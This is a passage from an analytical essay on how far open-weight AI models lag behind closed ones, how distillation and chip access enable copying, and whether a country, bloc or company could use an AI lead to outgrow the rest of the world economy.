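| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
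| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | May 2026 | 8–10 months |

The lag in the broad index was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it had changed little by the following May. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has varied more over a longer period. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a method similar to Raschka's, shows a lag of nearly ten months in December 2024 and between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

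The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that broad indexes make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. This is harder to do when the questions are secret. The comparison covers only 17 tests, and the private ones may also measure different skills.

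Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. It matched closed models four months older on short tasks, and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks against a whole network. Most open models in 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed models.

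AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has since held roughly steady. Kimi matched a closed model that dates from June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before release, so the gap might otherwise have been smaller.

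The leading companies are also close to one another in model performance. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave the model 55 points when it became available in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the models from OpenAI and Google had 53.

Krugman's model of innovation and imitation shows how such lags might affect the leaders' share of the market. Suppose the number of tasks that AI can do doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 0.69, and open models learn each new task after four months on average, an imitation rate of 3 a year. For every task that open models can do, there are then 0.69/3, or 0.23, that only the leaders can do, so the leaders are the only suppliers for about 19 percent of all tasks. With an average lag of nine months, that share would be about 34 percent.

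Once others can do a task, its price can fall sharply. In AISI's network tests, a long run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up.

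### How copying happens

Researchers publish many of their methods and take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs. Open-weight developers can also study and build on one another's models. But some copying depends directly on the leaders' sales.

A developer can send a leading model millions of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. This method, called distillation, transfers a model's ways of reasoning and solving problems without access to its weights or design. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Keeping an AI on its owner's servers gives less protection than a reader of Hanson's expected in 2008, because competitors can train their own models on the answers the owner sells.

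Developers that trail the leaders also need computers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Chinese developers kept close to the leaders by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in nearby countries and training on American models' answers. The rented chips alone may provide more computing power than Huawei's output. Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services in 2026 is equivalent to about a million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei's planned 1.5 million chips, at about half an H100 each, would be equivalent to about 0.75 million H100s.

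This explains how China can be four years behind in chips but only months behind in models. Knowledge of how to build a good model spreads quickly, and Chinese developers have used other countries' hardware to apply it. Trade has helped copying in AI, as Hanson expected, though it seems to have held copying back in French cotton spinning. The French could learn little about spinning from the British yarn they bought, whereas developers can use one AI's answers to train another.

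According to Parekh, the American government and AI companies moved to block all three routes in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, that will be good evidence that the small gap depended on continued access to American technology.

A rival can match a leader's model without matching its output. If two countries have equally capable models but one has seven times as much computing power, that country can run about seven times as many copies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run short of computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that this shortage gave Moonshot a practical reason to give away the weights, since other companies could then run the model on their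 own machines.

### Models that outsiders can't use

All these comparisons start from the day a closed model becomes available. As Raschka notes, a company may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. The true gap is

public gap + time the leader waits before release − time the follower waits

If the public gap is three months, but the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the true gap is six months. The true gap depends on both delays, and nobody outside the companies reliably knows either.

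Developers sometimes delay releasing a model on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences, because it feared that others would use the model for cyberattacks. Holding a model back may also slow imitation, since competitors can't easily distil a model they can't query, and it may hide how far ahead the developer is. Meanwhile the developer can use the model for its own research.

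A developer that stopped selling access to its best models would reveal less to rivals, who can learn from the models' answers. But it would also lose revenue that it needs to buy chips, memory and electricity from other companies, or have to persuade investors to replace that revenue. As long as it depends on those suppliers, it has a reason to keep selling access.

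## Whether an AI leader could outgrow everyone else

Even a developer that kept its best models to itself would start as a small part of the world economy. To dominate through growth alone, it would have to outproduce everyone else combined before they caught up. How long it would need depends mainly on how fast its output can double.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose a group produces a share *s* of world output. The rest of the world then produces (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much, and to match it the group must double its output

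log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*)

more times than the rest does. A group with 0.1 percent of world output needs about 10 extra doublings. The table assumes that the rest of the world doubles its output every 20 years, or grows by about 3.5 percent a year.

| Starting share | Extra doublings | Time if the group doubles yearly | Time if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.7 years | 1.6 months |
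| 10% | 3.2 | 3.3 years | 3.2 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.0 years | 6.7 months |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.5 years | 10.0 months |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 17.5 years | 16.7 months |

Self-sufficiency adds little to these times if it causes only a one-off loss of output. A fall in output to one-third adds 1.6 doublings, so the group with 0.1 percent would need about 12 years if its output doubles yearly, or 12 months if it doubles monthly. For a group that small, the trade formula with an elasticity of 5 predicts a larger loss of about 75 percent of income, which adds two doublings. Including intermediate goods raises the loss to 94 percent and the added doublings to four.

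Isolation causes a much longer delay if it also slows growth. If the same group doubled only every two years because it had to make everything itself, it would need 22 years instead of 10.5.

These times are illustrations, and they assume that nobody copies the group. If others follow the same path after a delay, the leader's output per unit of starting size exceeds theirs by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

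Over a delay of ten months, the longest of the measured lags for open-weight models, output grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles yearly and about 1,000 if it doubles monthly. Over three months, the factors are 1.2 and 8, respectively. Copying a factory would probably take longer than copying a model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also copies the leader. Copying closes a fraction δ of the gap in capability each month. The model defines catch-up time as the number of months for which the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. If we simplify the model by giving the leader a constant research speed *v* and the follower a constant speed *u*, the gap settles at (*v* − *u*)/δ and the catch-up time is

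ln(*v*/*u*)/δ

If copying closes the gap at a rate of 10 percent a month and the leader does research twice as fast as the follower, the leader could stop research for about 7 months before the follower caught up. If the leader does research ten times as fast, that rises to 23 months. If both sides' research became 100 times faster, the catch-up time would stay the same, but the gap in capability would become 100 times as large unless copying sped up too.

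### Why the largest bloc would pull ahead

In his article for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world completely, without attacking anyone. He starts with hyperbolic growth, in which larger economies grow faster. AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, so growth could keep speeding up.

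Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and one is 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the larger one is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as both speed up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's.

This comparison treats countries as isolated. Countries that trade contribute to one another's growth, so Davidson argues that trading blocs are the right unit to compare. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with one another, then under the hyperbolic equation American output would grow by only half before theirs became infinite. If the United States started with 60 percent of world output, its own output would become infinite first, and the other countries' output would have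 tripled by then.

The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely separate from other economies. In this model, interdependence protects only the larger bloc, so a minority with 40 percent of world output is not protected, however closely its members trade with one another.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output during the transition to advanced AI. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, as he says industrial Britain's did, its share would reach about 72 percent. The same relative growth would raise China's share from a fifth to two-thirds.

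A group of allies could also reach the threshold together. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent of world output, but the group would fall below half if Australia alone left. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes Pax Silica, an existing partnership whose members cooperate on supply chains for AI. The partnership includes Japan and Qatar, and nothing in the paper suggests that its members would stop trading with countries outside it.

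Members of such a bloc might also worry that a smaller bloc would later form within it. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. One reader doubted that a government could do this once a few owners of AI had most of the wealth.

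### What it would cost to stop trading

No country can make everything an AI economy needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that began with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more likely. A leader able to withstand the loss of trade might also threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

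The argument depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest produce 40. If the leader loses its only source of chipmaking machines and its output falls by two thirds, while the others' output falls by half, each side produces 20 units and the leader no longer has a majority. Under the simple trade formula, the larger side loses less than the smaller side (10 percent against 17), but that formula is least reliable for inputs with no good substitute.

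### Copying, and factories on foreign soil

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that other countries can copy the leader, learning from its discoveries rather than having to make them. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

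Followers can have plenty of skilled AI researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. These numbers would matter less if AI did most of the research.

Private companies have little reason to prevent copying on their country's behalf. If an American firm sells advanced robots to a German one, both profit, and other German firms can then study the robots. The American firm gains nothing by protecting the rest of the American economy from German competitors. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop many profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer for a time.

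Davidson describes two situations in which a government might make that effort. A small group might seize power and use obedient AIs to run the state, or democracies might agree to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries, much as they already restrict chips. Without that effort, he expects a lot of copying, largely because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States.

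In his example, American AIs tell workers in Germany how to make robots with existing German machines. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several AI companies compete for German factories, the factory owners might keep most of the profit. A single AI company with a monopoly could take much more of it.

This is close to Hanson's claim that a newcomer enriches the partners it needs. Davidson adds that American companies might eventually buy the factories or tell their AIs not to help anyone copy American products. Discussing the article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier collected cases of small groups conquering large empires, compared these robots to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. Having the robots on its soil does little to protect a country if foreigners own them and set the rules, although Davidson replied that the German government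 could tax them.

### Whether a small country could do it

Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, provided it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He was confident that a lead of years would be enough, and thought months might be.

His main reason was that people would still copy at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers might still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it. By then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because an AI company whose researchers are all AIs has few people for a foreign government to recruit.

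If progress were 100 times faster than usual, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thought that a military lead of 20 to 40 years could let a country the size of Israel defeat one the size of the United States. He had already argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could gain such an advantage even if AI progressed without a sudden jump.

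In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of that post's key arguments "importantly flawed". He had come to think a decisive advantage becomes less likely when many groups contribute to progress, but he still believed it was possible.

Davidson answered that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying too, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. The two were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo pictured human engineers trying to copy an advanced AI's products, while Davidson expected the engineers to have good AIs of their own.

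The outcome then depends on how far behind those AIs are. Davidson estimated that during a burst of rapid AI self-improvement, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He conceded that copying could be too slow during the burst, but he expected the burst to end and followers to reach about the same level while industry still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow so fast during the burst that followers would catch up too late.

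Kokotajlo also noticed a problem with his own example. He thought that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would catch up quickly. A small country might therefore struggle to keep its lead long enough to use it.

### A single company and its suppliers

A company would have a harder task than a country. Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other productive capital. He values all such capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output.

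If the company had acquired $1 trillion of capital and kept its monopoly for another nine months, doubling its capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion. Doubling once a year would leave it with less than a fifth of $9 trillion. Growth could also start more slowly and speed up. One reader calculated that an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough if the doubling time halved whenever the company's capital grew eightfold.

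Davidson first applied his estimate of a one-year doubling time to this case, then decided that AI would be much more capable by the time the race to build factories began. He came to think the company's chances were better than he had supposed, but he would still bet against it. In one scenario he considered, the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital. It would need to double its capital every 17 days on average to match the rest of the world within those six months.

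The leading AI company would also grow faster with help from existing manufacturers, which could ask for a large share of the profits. Davidson's example was ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. If the company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML had used many years of its suppliers' output to build up its factories, so replacing it would take months even for a very capable AI. But he conceded that ASML can hold out only if it expects a second customer, and that if the leader can sabotage its rivals for years, even a monopoly supplier might have to accept the leader's terms.

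A company might also gain a large share of the economy by buying it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an "AI black hole" in which governments give AI companies special legal treatment so that their countries can compete. This helps the companies buy other industries, such as energy and logistics. Other firms and countries come to depend on the companies' systems, and the companies can punish them by withdrawing access. Total output might even shrink. Carvalho presents this catastrophe as unlikely, and it requires that rivals struggle to catch up with the leading models.

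### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leader might lose its advantage even after outgrowing the rest of the world. If technology reached a limit, the leader would stop improving and others could catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.

A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the resources in space and keep that share after others had caught up technologically. But if countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, space would not help any of them become dominant. A country with perhaps 60 percent of output could use space to become dominant only by reaching the resources first and excluding everyone else. Davidson doesn't settle whether it could do this, and other countries would have a strong reason to object before it had finished claiming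 them.

### Countries that follow years later

Much of the 2026 work on this question concerns how far other countries might fall behind. The Council of Economic Advisers collects estimates that AI will raise output by 1 to 45 percent, most of them over about ten years. Even if the United States alone gained the full 45 percent, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 percent.

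These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The White House paper leaves aside AI that can do everything people do, but for that case it cites Hanson's 2001 model, in which output grows by 45 percent a year.

Copying has kept the leading countries' AI models fairly close. According to Microsoft figures in the White House paper, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by 11 months. AI use is much less even, with low-income countries accounting for less than 1 percent of it in 2024.

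*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a note accompanying an online calculator from Coefficient Giving, estimates what such delays could cost poorer countries. In the main scenario, annual growth in the richest economies rises from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years as machines take over all tasks. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later.

The eventual gap between a country that gets the boost immediately and the same country with a delay is

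e^(*BD*)

where *B* is the extra annual growth and *D* is the delay in years. With *B* at 0.16 and *D* at 10, the country without the delay ends up almost five times as rich. The gap stops widening after 25 years, when both versions are growing equally fast, but it never closes. The result is sensitive to how much machines can eventually do.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | Income gap from a ten-year delay |
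|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 12.1% | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 18% | 5.0 times |

The delay comes partly from low wages. In an example from an accompanying post on the blog ChatGDP, a robot costs $50,000 a year. An employer in Seattle saves $15,000 by using it to replace a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer loses $48,000. Low wages helped the follower in Brezis and colleagues' model of overtaking because they made an immature method worth trying. Here they discourage adoption because the new method replaces workers.

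Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought a fixed delay was too optimistic. Many poor countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Countries that did catch up often began with exports made by low-paid workers, and robots might take over that work.

ChatGDP accepts that richer economies will buy more minerals and tourism from poorer ones but doubts that this will make up for the delay. Trade would do much more for countries that export what the new machines need than for those that export what the machines can replace, just as textile machines in the nineteenth century increased demand for raw cotton but displaced Indian cloth.

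Rich countries could fall behind too if they lost access to the best models. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that Anthropic's first list of organisations with access to Mythos contained no foreign firms or governments. By late May, a few American firms had been using the most capable model for two months. An executive order then gave the American government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before their release. If output doubles every year, a two-month lead gives the leader only about 12 percent more output, but if output doubles every month, the leader has four times as much.

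Leicht warns these countries against trying to build everything themselves. If a government makes its firms use worse domestic AI, their costs rise and they also need protection from foreign competitors, and then so do the firms that buy from them. Taiwan and South Korea could open their protected industries to competition later because they were growing faster than the outside world. A country that grew by 3 percent a year while the rest grew by 18 percent would, after ten years, be about a quarter of its former size relative to them. Opening up would therefore become harder the longer it waited.

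Leicht recommends offering things that AI companies can't easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment, skilled manufacturing or sites for data centres, in return for guaranteed access. This is Hanson's form of protection, and Leicht acknowledges that it may not last, because new technology can make any supplier unnecessary.

### Economists who expect bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate enough for these calculations to matter soon. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on the idea that one badly performed task can hold back everything else. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. But they expect further automation to speed up growth only slowly, because the tasks that people still do will continue to limit output.

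A simple version has ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half. Output is then

*Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀)

In an example with ten tasks, all done at the same level, output rises by only 11 percent if AI can do an unlimited amount of one task. Output doubles if AI can do this for five tasks and rises tenfold if it can for nine. It can rise a hundredfold if all the workers then move to the last task. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the last task or more people do it.

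If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In their extreme case, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the same weak links could make AI more dangerous, because someone could use it to damage one link and disrupt everything that depends on that link.

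Coey attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). Bayesian Investor reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

Bottlenecks limit total growth, but one country could still overtake the rest if it alone had the new method. A tenfold gain in output would take the United States from 25 to about 77 percent of the world total. Bottlenecks protect other countries only if they slow the leader enough for others to copy the method, or if they affect inputs that the leader has to buy.

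### The assumptions that decide the result

The table shows how long a leader would take to match the rest of the world if it reached each growth rate immediately, nobody copied it and the rest kept doubling every 20 years.

| Leader's annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Starting with 25% of output | Starting with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Jones's fastest scenario, for 2040 | 12.5 years | 79 years |
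| 18% | Latham-Proença, full automation | 8.4 years | 53 years |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 4.8 years | 30 years |
| 45% | Hanson's 2001 model | 3.3 years | 21 years |
| 100% | Output doubles every year | 1.7 years | 10.5 years |

None of these rates would let a small company overtake the world within the 3-to-10-month lags now seen between AI models. The company would need to double its output about every month or hold a monopoly for many years. The United States could overtake the world with slower growth, but it would have to keep other countries from using the same methods for years, even though much of the equipment and many of the customers would be abroad.

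The size of the leader's advantage also depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. In the Coefficient Giving model, growth levels off at 18 percent, so a fixed delay leads to a fixed gap. In Davidson's hyperbolic case, the same delay leads to an ever larger gap. The leader must also keep enough of the profits from its trade, or its partners will grow along with it.

Even a very large share of output might not give the leader political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that an economic lead that large would probably bring new technology that could eventually stop a nuclear power from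 striking back.
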